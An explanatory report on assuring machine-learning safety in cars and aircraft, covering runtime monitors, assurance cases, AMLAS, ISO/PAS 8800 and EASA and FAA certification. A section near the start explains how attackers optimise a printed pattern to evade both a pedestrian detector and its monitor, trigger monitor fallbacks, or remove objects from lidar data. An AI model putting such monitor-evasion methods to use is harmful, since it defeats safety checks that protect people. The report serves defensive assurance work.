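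Monitors are more useful for conditions that last, such as a dirty lens, dense fog or a speed outside the operational design domain. If the carmaker declares that the detector works at night only up to 35 km/h, a light sensor and the speedometer are enough to check the limit, and engineers can verify the rule like any other code. For more complicated conditions, the monitor may be a learned component. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues use a motorway detector to permit hands-off driving, and they require the car to confirm its location by diverse sensing. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs its own requirements and evidence.

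### Attacks on the second channel and the monitor

The radar's figure of 1 in 100 applies to pedestrians who are not trying to hide. The printed coat doesn't change the radar's echoes, so a channel that works on a different physical principle makes this attack harder. But an attacker can also attack the other channel. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined what happens when an object temporarily vanishes from lidar data. If the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the following car braked late and crashed in 27.3% of runs. By then the vehicle had reappeared in the data, but the controller treated it as a new object, much as Uber's software discarded the tracking history of the woman in Tempe.

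A monitor that reads the network's internal values is an even easier target. An attacker who adjusts the coat's pixels to lower the pedestrian score can add the monitor's alarm value to the quantity being minimised, to search for a pattern that keeps both low. The attacker needs a copy of the monitor or a similar one.

Attackers sometimes want to trigger the runtime monitor. If a car slows down or switches off emergency braking whenever its monitor flags an image as unfamiliar, a strange roadside poster may be enough to cause that response. The threat analysis therefore has to list the monitor, its threshold and the fallback as assets, alongside the detector.

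### After release

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation, including collecting field data, evaluating the risks the data reveal, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining. These measures are necessary even for a frozen model, because its environment changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. Its example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. For the pedestrian detector, a city dimming its street lamps could also cause covariate shift. Ageing sensors cause it too, for instance when a worn mounting makes the camera vibrate.

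Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any violation in operation that would invalidate the safety case. The car cannot log a pedestrian it never detected, so the carmaker needs another signal. It could save the images whenever the driver brakes hard and neither sensor has detected a pedestrian. Since at least nine in ten drivers brake in time, this would record most of the misses, but reviewers would have to separate them from cases where the driver braked for a dog, a pothole or a red light.

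How quickly the carmaker notices drift depends on the size of the fleet. At the tolerated miss rate, a million cars miss about 25 people a month. If the rate doubled, reviewers would find about 50, which would practically never happen by chance at the tolerated rate, so one month of data is enough to detect the change. A fleet of 10,000 cars misses about three people a year at the tolerated rate and six if the rate doubles. Even at the tolerated rate, six or more misses would occur in about one year in twelve, so a year of data would not settle whether the rate had doubled. Small fleets therefore have to rely more on indirect signs, such as a change in the average brightness of the images. These signs can be monitored without reviewers, but they do not show that the detector has become worse.

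Field data are useful only if someone compares them with the carmaker's claims before release. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking each monitor's output to the claim or assumption it concerns. If the carmaker assumed that pushchairs make up 1 encounter in 1,000 and the recordings show 1 in 300, engineers would see at once that the detector's miss rate for pushchairs matters more than they had assumed.

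When the evidence shows that a new network is needed, clause 14 lists four steps: retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. With a large fleet, the carmaker can replace the old test results quickly. It could install the new network in every car without connecting it to the brakes, and compare its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. A million cars have 300,000 night-time encounters in less than four days. Four days of data from June would not cover snow, so the engineers would still have to wait for winter or stage snowy conditions separately.

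Retraining the detector also changes which people it misses, so the radar's share of those misses has to be measured again. A monitor that reads the network's internal values must be retrained too. *EvoEye* (2026), a monitor for self-driving cars, shows how much new data can improve a monitor. Its first version detected none of the unsafe images in a set of hard cases. After its own selection process acquired data aimed at its weaknesses, it reached F1 scores of 22% to 26% in one traffic scenario and 48% to 49% in the other. The F1 score penalizes both missed unsafe images and false alarms, and a perfect monitor would score 100%.

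Because assurance in ASTM's approach comes from the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, developers can improve the learned autopilot after certification with few changes to the approval, as long as those parts stay the same. For the pedestrian detector, however, the safety claim for the camera and radar together depends on how many people the network misses. Every retrained network therefore needs new evidence and approval, unless a regulator has approved the change in advance, as some do for medical devices.

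## The assurance case: joining the evidence in one argument

By now the carmaker has fault-injection results, a count of missed pedestrians, a threat analysis and a plan for monitoring its cars on the road. Different teams produced these under different standards and in different units, and a certifier must use all of them to decide whether the car is acceptably safe. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such evidence to a stated conclusion, and a safety case is an assurance case whose conclusion is about safety. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), safety cases have been an accepted method for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors.

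A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 1 night-time encounter in 100,000". Evidence, such as a report on 300,000 encounters without a miss, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it combines the rule of three with reasons to think that the test encounters are independent and resemble those in traffic. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as a rule that bridges what people know or assume and the claim they are investigating. The context specifies the conditions under which the claim applies, such as the software release and the operational design domain.

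A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in the case, its evidence or the step between them. For example, the labellers may have overlooked people in dark coats. The engineers can address this doubt by repeating some of the drives with a thermal camera, or they can accept part of it and record that as a remaining risk.

Most engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the meaning of such diagrams remains largely informal. If two test reports support one claim, a reader may not know whether the claim needs both or only one.

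### A case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the example car has both the camera and the radar. The top claim is that emergency braking with this release of the network is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 60 km/h. The context defines "acceptably safe" as meeting the carmaker's acceptance criterion of one night-time collision per 10 million hours. A full case would need similar branches for false braking.

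| Cause of harm | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Random hardware faults stop the function less than once in 10 million hours, and the conventional code meets ISO 26262 at ASIL B | Fault injection with error-correcting memory in place, checksum tests, code reviews, unit tests |
| Functional insufficiency | Camera and radar together miss at most 1 night-time encounter in 100,000 | 300,000 encounters in which at least one sensor detected the pedestrian in time |
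| Attack | The carmaker has treated every attack path with a high risk value and responds to new ones | Threat analysis, track tests with printed patterns, a test in which the car rejects a modified network, a monitoring plan |

The claim about attacks contains no rate, so adding up the three branches cannot produce a single figure. Someone has to judge whether the three claims together justify the top-level claim.

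The branches look separate, but several assumptions support more than one of them.

| Joint assumption | Malfunction | Functional insufficiency | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars run the network that the engineers tested | Fault injection covered only those parameters | The miss rate applies only to that network | Nobody has replaced the parameters |
| Nine in ten drivers brake in time themselves | The hazard is ASIL B | The car may miss ten people for each tolerated collision | Most drivers stop for a person in a printed coat |
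| Camera and radar fail independently | They share no power supply or computer | Darkness does not hide the same people from both | The coat hides its wearer only from the camera |
| The labels are correct | No software bug deleted boxes | The test counts every miss | Nobody poisoned the data |

If only half of the drivers brake in time, the controllability grade rises from C2 to C3, and the hazard becomes ASIL C. The tolerated miss rate falls to 1 in 500,000, so the engineers need 1.5 million encounters without a miss instead of 300,000. If each team keeps its own copy of the assumption, one may correct its figure while the other does not. Each shared assumption should therefore appear once in the case, linked to every branch that depends on it and paired with a fleet measurement that would show if it were false. For the braking assumption, the carmaker could record how often drivers brake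 before the system does.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is guidance from the University of York on building the part of the assurance case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a fragment of the argument.

| Stage | What it could involve for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Describe the car and its streets, and give the camera its share of the requirement, at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters |
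| 2. Safety requirements | Translate this for the network: a score of at least 0.5 in three consecutive images before the car is 23 metres away at 60 km/h |
| 3. Data management | Specify relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data, then create sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Train several networks, log the design choices and select one with the internal test data |
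| 5. Model verification | Have an independent team test that network on data the developers have not seen |
| 6. Model deployment | Install it in the car, run realistic scenarios and log its errors |

A failure at one stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for this to the overall safety case. If the vehicle engineers had specified 16 metres instead of 23, the developers could complete every stage and the car would still hit people at 60 km/h.

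The translation in stage 2 can also fail. Hawkins, who builds a similar argument for the traffic-sign network, combines the 95% requirement for stop signs with two others, on avoiding false detections and on locating each sign within 1.2 metres. The combined requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure depends on how many signs the network finds, how many it falsely detects and how accurately it places its boxes. But a network that finds 92% of the signs and makes no other error could score 0.92. It would meet the combined requirement while missing 8% of the signs, when the original requirement allows 5%. Hawkins notes that developers have to justify the threshold, and an assessor should look for defeaters at steps like this.

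*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. These components have no fixed training set, so stage 3 produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see. The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Developers ran 1,000 trials, and a verification team then ran 500 more, plus 250 that started close to the obstacle.

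| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Verification trials | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collides | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of its requirements in the harder trials, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The evidence from the ordinary trials is also weaker than it looks. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would succeed in at least 60.2% of 1,000 trials about one time in twelve. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, so the average time doesn't establish that the vehicle meets it.

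Imrie and colleagues list outputs for the six stages, but none deals specifically with attackers. The argument includes attacks only if the safety requirements from stage 1 cover them, so the carmaker has to add the printed coat to those requirements or build the attack branch elsewhere.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask for

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 among the standards that promote assurance cases. Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the result. According to All About Industries, a trade publication, the specification does not allow developers to reduce safety to one metric or a final test report. In Hawkins's application, the evidence comes from the requirements, the data, the development log and the independent verification.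 The record should also include the known insufficiencies.

ISO leaves thresholds to each project, so the pedestrian detector's 1 in 100,000 can serve as the quantitative target. The reasons for believing that the test encounters resemble traffic form a qualitative argument. If those reasons are poor, a test result that meets the target is weak evidence that the detector will meet it in traffic.

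Annex B gives an example argument for supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers for training. The 2024 draft also has examples of "assurance claim points", places in the diagram where the developers separately justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The developers of the pedestrian detector could use one to justify the assumption that the labels are correct, citing the drives with a thermal camera.

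ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause on security, and its scope does not include attacks as a cause of risk. The carmaker can base the attack branch of the assurance case on ISO/SAE 21434, which requires cybersecurity arguments, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025).

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to the example car. Its evaluation centres on the safety case, which UN rules for automated driving also require. The standard lists many topics that the case has to address, from sensor faults to the behaviour of other road users, but prescribes no technology or pass mark. It requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim no longer holds on the road. It also requires a security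 plan but leaves the methods to security standards.

A list of topics makes it harder to forget one, but companies can still cover the topics with weak arguments, so much depends on the independent assessor.

### The runway alignment study

The report by Paul and colleagues, mostly engineers at GE Aerospace, is an unusually detailed attempt to build such an argument for a neural network in aviation. The FAA sponsored the report and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy, according to a notice in the report. The team had previously tried its method on a DAL D function, whose failure would have minor consequences, and assumed DAL A for this hypothetical system to make the test harder.

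The three cameras are on the nose and both wings, and their networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The autopilot steers by the combined estimate. The hazard assessment found failure conditions at three levels. The whole system can lose steering or steer wrongly. The group of cameras and networks can deliver no data or misleading data. A single network can fail because an image contains ordinary disturbances that were not in its training data, or because the input has changed over time and the filter in front of the network rejects it. The catastrophic rating at the upper two levels leads to DAL A.

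The argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for an alternative to existing software guidance:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

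For intent, the developers have to show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples, and that nobody uses the network outside its intended scope. For correctness, they have to justify the training process and verify the network after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. They must use separate data for development and verification. Image preparation must also be identical in training, testing and flight. The remaining software and hardware can follow existing guidance such as DO-178C.

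Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show, because engineers cannot trace each part of a network to a requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore require the developers to list every condition in which the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to counter each with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. They argue that if every condition has a countermeasure, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

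This conclusion follows only if the list of failure conditions is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for real-world systems. The innocuity argument thus depends on an assumption that nobody can test directly. A similar problem arises with the unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448.

One countermeasure requires the flight computer to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But if all three networks are copies and make the same error at night, their estimates agree and the computer does not announce a failure.

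The measured performance makes this a realistic concern. Paul and colleagues compared five networks, each with fewer than 200 neurons, trained on simulated images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The table gives the networks' squared errors.

| Training images | Error in the three daytime conditions | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 to 4.7 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 to 3.9 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 1.2 to 3.9 | 78.5 |
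| Night | 58.1 to 71.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 2.7 to 3.7 | 15.7 |

For the study, the team chose the network trained on all conditions, which had 179,327 training images. It did better at night than even the network trained only on night images, so adding night images might not close the gap. The errors combine a squared distance with a squared angle, so they do not convert into metres off the centre line, and the example requirements include no tolerance to compare them with. All the images came from a simulated camera on the right wing at one airport, so they provide no evidence about the cameras on the nose and the left wing.

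The study barely addresses attacks. Its example requirement on training data covers "all known non-adversarial" variations, so it does not cover an adversarial pattern painted on the runway. The intent argument excludes poisoned data by requiring clean data, but it does not specify how to show that the data are clean.

Paul and colleagues leave open how the filter should recognise unsuitable images, how to test whether data are representative, how to detect failures in flight, and how to give a network a failure probability comparable to a sensor's. They also do not supply the evidence to support the premises for this system. The study therefore offers a structure for a DAL A argument but does not demonstrate that a network could satisfy it.

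### When a safety case persuades without being right

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case for the aircraft type had been finished the year before. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The independent adviser approved it without reading the reports.

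The Nimrod safety case was poorly done, so the accident does not show that good cases fail. It does show that a long document can reassure people who should be worried. There is little independent evidence that cases prevent accidents, partly because accidents in these industries are rare, and partly because the companies that write cases also have inspectors, trained staff and other safeguards, whose effects are hard to separate from that of the argument.

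Engineers can also be tempted to write a safety case for a learned component after reaching their conclusion. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that engineers sometimes draw the assurance case diagram to document decisions they have already made. A carmaker could train 20 networks, write a case only for the one that passed, and leave out the other 19, although selecting the network this way weakens the evidence.

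A numerical estimate of confidence in the whole case depends heavily on how the doubts about its evidence are related. Suppose a case needs 132 pieces of evidence to be sound, and a reviewer is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all the pieces are sound is 0.99¹³², or about 27%. If one shared doubt lies behind all of them, the probability is 99%.

Quantifying confidence in an assurance case also takes time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates the time three methods would take on an argument with 357 nodes, close to the average of 370 in six published cases. The estimates are 13, 14 and 26 hours if software supplies sensible default settings. These times are modelled, and most of the time comes from an assumed five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence.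 Five minutes is enough to check whether someone signed a form but not to review a test of 300,000 encounters, so in practice the work would probably take much longer.

### Explicit doubts and independent review

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to counter confirmation bias. Its users must look for defeaters and either refute them or openly accept them as remaining risks. They must also justify each step of reasoning with a side claim. For the pedestrian detector, engineers replace a claim about traffic with one about 300,000 test encounters. The side claim is that the test encounters resemble traffic, and its defeaters might be dimmed street lamps, new types of pushchair or drivers who no longer pay attention.

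Bloomfield and Rushby call the aim indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. This seems too ambitious for a camera on a city street, where new triggering conditions keep appearing. A more modest goal would be to record which new information should reopen the case.

Chen and colleagues find that Assurance 2.0 offers no standard way to divide a large claim, so people writing a case can miss whole topics. They propose dividing the claim into requirements, verification and the period after release, then examining each phase under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Under "people", an engineer might well think of drivers who trust the car too much. But the headings will not prompt anyone to think of the woman with the pushchair unless somebody already suspects that unusual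 objects matter.

Language models can now suggest defeaters in large numbers, so the bottleneck is judging them. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 suggestions for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts rated whether each defeater identified the flaw, its place in the case and the reason for concern. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.442, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When rating the reasons in the cruise control case, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), while chance alone would produce about 57% agreement.

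Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on ratings where the experts agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, and its ratings were more consistent with each expert's than the experts' were with each other. The program could save reviewers time, but it learned to imitate judgements about how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds. The experiment did not test whether highly rated defeaters were more likely to reveal a real danger.

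The disagreement suggests that one independent reviewer's approval is weak evidence, even if the reviewer reads everything. Two reviewers who record their doubts separately before comparing them would at least expose where the case depends on opinion. Giving them a budget for new tests would help more. For example, if a reviewer doubts the labels, a week of night drives with a thermal camera will resolve more of that doubt than another discussion of the diagram.

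## What aviation authorities accept

In aviation, the authority that approves the aircraft decides whether a safety argument is acceptable. EASA and the FAA broadly agree on what makes learned components difficult to certify, but they began with different approaches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA writes general guidance first and judges applications against it, while the FAA works through individual applications and expects general rules to follow. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, would all save money if one process satisfied both authorities.

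### EASA's levels of AI

EASA (2026) described four levels of application, sorted by how much they leave to their users, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The split into A and B in the table follows *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on EASA's latest concept paper.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
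| 1 | Helps someone to take in information (1A) or choose an action (1B) | Make every decision |
| 2 | Decides and acts automatically, towards the user's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Oversee it and can override it |
| 3 | Acts with full authority | Step in from a distance when alerted (3A), or take no part (3B) |

Suppose a manufacturer installs the pedestrian detector in an aircraft, so that the aircraft stops when someone walks in front of it on a taxiway. The detector would be Level 2 because it brakes by itself and the pilot can override it.

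EASA's AI level depends on a system's authority, not on the harm it could do. A Level 1 adviser that suggests a wrong landing speed can do more harm than a Level 2 system that dims the cabin lights. EASA therefore also uses the DAL, which depends on the harm a failure could do, to decide how much evidence to ask for.

### Learning assurance and the W

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V that runs from requirements down to code and back up through tests. In a joint report on neural networks, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V to make a W.

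For the detector on the taxiing aircraft, the first V starts with the requirement to miss at most 1 person in 100,000 encounters and a description of the taxiways, weather and light in which the detector must work. The engineers derive data requirements from these, collect and label images, and train the network on ordinary computers. They then test it on data kept out of training, which brings them to the middle peak of the W. In the second V, they convert the network for the aircraft's own computer, install it and test it again, this time as part of the aircraft.

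The middle peak of EASA's W-shaped development process is the main addition to the traditional V-shaped one. At this peak, engineers must show that the network has learned the right thing before anyone turns it into avionics software. EASA calls the whole effort learning assurance, meaning planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust.

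EASA has broken this down into numbered objectives. The table gives some that Bezzecchi and colleagues discuss.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set requirements for the quality of the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify the data against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and check the model against them on independent data that reflect real operations |
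| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on generalisation |
| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained model and the installed one, and show that the changes do no harm |

LM-06 is comparatively easy to meet. If the engineers round the detector's 10 million parameters to 8-bit integers, they can run the same recorded images through both versions and compare the scores. LM-04 is much harder, because the bounds that learning theory gives for such a network are far too loose to support a limit of 1 miss in 100,000. In practice, the applicant would have to rely on statistics from a large independent test.

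EASA also expects two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need enough technical detail to trace why a model behaved as it did, and pilots or controllers need enough to judge its advice while using it. The system has to record data for monitoring and accident investigations. Where nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects further safety measures. This seems sensible, because an explanation can help an engineer find out why the network gave the woman with the pushchair a score of 0.3, but it doesn't make the network detect her.

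### No learned parts at DAL A or B

EASA will initially reject any application in which a learned component includes hardware or software items at DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this limit to a lack of operational experience and of accepted assurance techniques. An applicant can't avoid it by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level. EASA also accepts only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service.

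Test statistics also support a limit at about this point. For large aeroplanes, the usual targets are at most one major failure in 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one catastrophic failure in a billion. These severities usually correspond to DAL C, B and A respectively. By the rule of three, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need about five weeks without a failure to show that it meets the target for DAL C, ten years for DAL B and a thousand years for DAL A. Evidence from the development process normally makes up for the lack of such long tests, but it is much weaker for a trained network.

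If the safety assessment rated a collision with a person on the taxiway as hazardous, the detector would need DAL B, and EASA would not consider it no matter how few people it missed. The runway alignment system in the FAA-sponsored study is at DAL A, which is even further from what EASA would consider.

The limit applies to the assurance level, which doesn't always match the severity of the harm. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) points out that a catastrophic failure leads to DAL A in a large passenger aircraft, but may lead only to DAL C in many small ones. A learned component whose failure could destroy a light aircraft might therefore stay within the limit.

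### From concept paper to rule

EASA has published its objectives in a series of concept papers. The first, from December 2021, covered Level 1, and Issue 2, from March 2024, added Level 2. EASA describes Issue 2 as a set of usable objectives, but not yet as definitive or detailed guidance. Issue 2 partly applies the objectives to example projects, including a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

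A concept paper can still become binding through a special condition, a requirement that EASA can add when a design has features the existing rules don't cover. EASA wrote *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition under the specifications for small aeroplanes, after applicants proposed to install neural networks. The condition requires applicants to show that they comply with every applicable objective of the first concept paper. EASA did not consult the public on the condition, on the grounds that it had already done so on the paper.

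EASA now wants to replace this arrangement with general rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which aviation law has to take into account. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, for supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

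The proposal is not in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA lists rules for possible amendment in areas including air traffic management, aerodromes and aircrew licensing. Until that work is complete, applicants depend on special conditions and certification review items, documents in which EASA settles a question for a single project.

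On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3. It took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls this issue the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

At Level 3, the person who would normally correct the system may be far away or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two substitutes. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the first one. Delegated oversight resembles ASTM's arrangement of a monitor and a recovery function, and has the same weakness, because a system that monitors a pedestrian detector needs its own way of finding people.

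The essay also describes a new idea, net safety benefit, under which EASA could lower the required assurance level by one if an applicant shows that an AI makes flying safer overall. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, the level could not fall below a set minimum, and a special EASA board would decide. If EASA keeps its present limit, a function at DAL B might drop to DAL C and become eligible. The idea has merit, since refusing a system that prevents more accidents than it causes also leads to deaths. But the applicant has to demonstrate the benefit before the system has flown much, so EASA would be accepting less evidence on the basis of a prediction. The essay mentions "shadow operations", in which a system collects data in service, and these could supply some of the missing experience.

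Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA was already handling applications from several manufacturers and expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether EASA has granted any. Its conference paper of September 2026 lists concept papers, proposed rules and research but no approved product, and describes AI in aircraft certification as "being explored". The paper is about policy, so it could have left out an individual approval, but a first approval would have been an obvious thing to include.

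### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA wants to keep existing safety methods and add new ones only where the existing ones clearly don't work. At first it will approve only "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing during use. It wants to begin with functions that can do little harm, and to gain experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design it must remain responsible.

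When existing rules don't settle a question, the FAA uses an issue paper, which records the question and the method of compliance agreed with the applicant. In a panel discussion reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years, compared trying to regulate every possibility in advance with building up from concrete examples. The drawback of building from examples is that each agreement covers one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, so that other companies can see what to expect.

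The FAA has nevertheless told industry, in general terms, that it expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and show that the installed system meets them. The table applies these characteristics to the pedestrian detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data | The network finds the people whom the labellers marked |
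| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain and outside it | Its scores on city streets, and on a motorway where it was never meant to work |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | At most 1 miss in 100,000 night-time encounters |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | 95%, after 300,000 encounters without a miss |
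| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input does | The fall in a pedestrian's score when the image gets darker |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Images of every kind of pedestrian in every kind of light and weather |

Some of these definitions are debatable. "Level of confidence" could mean confidence in the measured error rate, as in the table, or the model's certainty about each output. The FAA also counts everything the model does inside its operational design domain as intended behaviour, including errors that nobody intended. The woman with the pushchair was on a city street at night, which is inside that domain, so the model's score of 0.3 for her would be an error but not unintended behaviour.

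Data completeness is the hardest of the six for a camera because engineers cannot list everything it might see. When a component has only a few numerical inputs, they can cover the ranges with data.

### The cruise-level adviser

The best-documented case under the FAA's approach is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, which suggests the best altitude to fly at. Collins used a small neural network to replace existing software that took a lot of computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and a poor suggestion would mainly waste fuel, so the function is at DAL D. In EASA's scheme it would be at Level 1B.

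Collins chose the function because it was harmless. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that the function was not a new capability and that the company wanted to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

Collins first submitted a white paper with three parts:

- the network's design, its purpose and its operational design domain
- the training data, how the engineers had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
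- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The approval covers the method of compliance. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report approval of finished equipment containing the network.

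The network did not get a lower assurance level for being a small part of a larger piece of software. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, until there is more experience, the FAA wants AI to meet the same safety benchmarks as equivalent conventional systems. A reduction would also have left the FAA with nothing to examine, because the next level down is DAL E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives.

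The case is evidence that the existing process can accommodate a neural network, but two features that the taxiway detector lacks make it easier than most. The old algorithm can calculate the right answer for any input, so the engineers could in principle compare the network with it as often as they liked, without human labellers. A cruise-level calculation also probably needs only a few inputs, such as weight, wind and temperature.

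DAL D also avoids the parts of DO-178C that fit networks worst. Low-level requirements that trace to the code and measurement of code coverage apply only from DAL C upward. A company that wants to put a network into a DAL C function will have to agree with the FAA on what replaces them, and the adviser is not a precedent for that.

### ED-324/ARP6983

The joint guidelines from EUROCAE and SAE are meant to fill this gap. If both authorities accept them, a company could use one method on both sides of the Atlantic, as it does with DO-178C. The first issue covers only frozen models from supervised learning, up to DAL C and the corresponding levels for ground equipment. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. Applicants still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the guidelines if it assigns a level above DAL C. In their slides, SAE International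 and EUROCAE describe these limits as a safety measure in their own right, because they keep the new technology away from the most dangerous functions.

Aircraft engineers normally divide a system into items, each a piece of hardware or software with its own requirements. The guidelines add an intermediate unit, the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers treat it as a single entity for assurance. A constituent can contain several items. For the taxiing aircraft, one item might be the program that resizes the camera images and another the chip that runs the network. A constituent can also be part of one item, as when a small network runs inside a larger flight management program.

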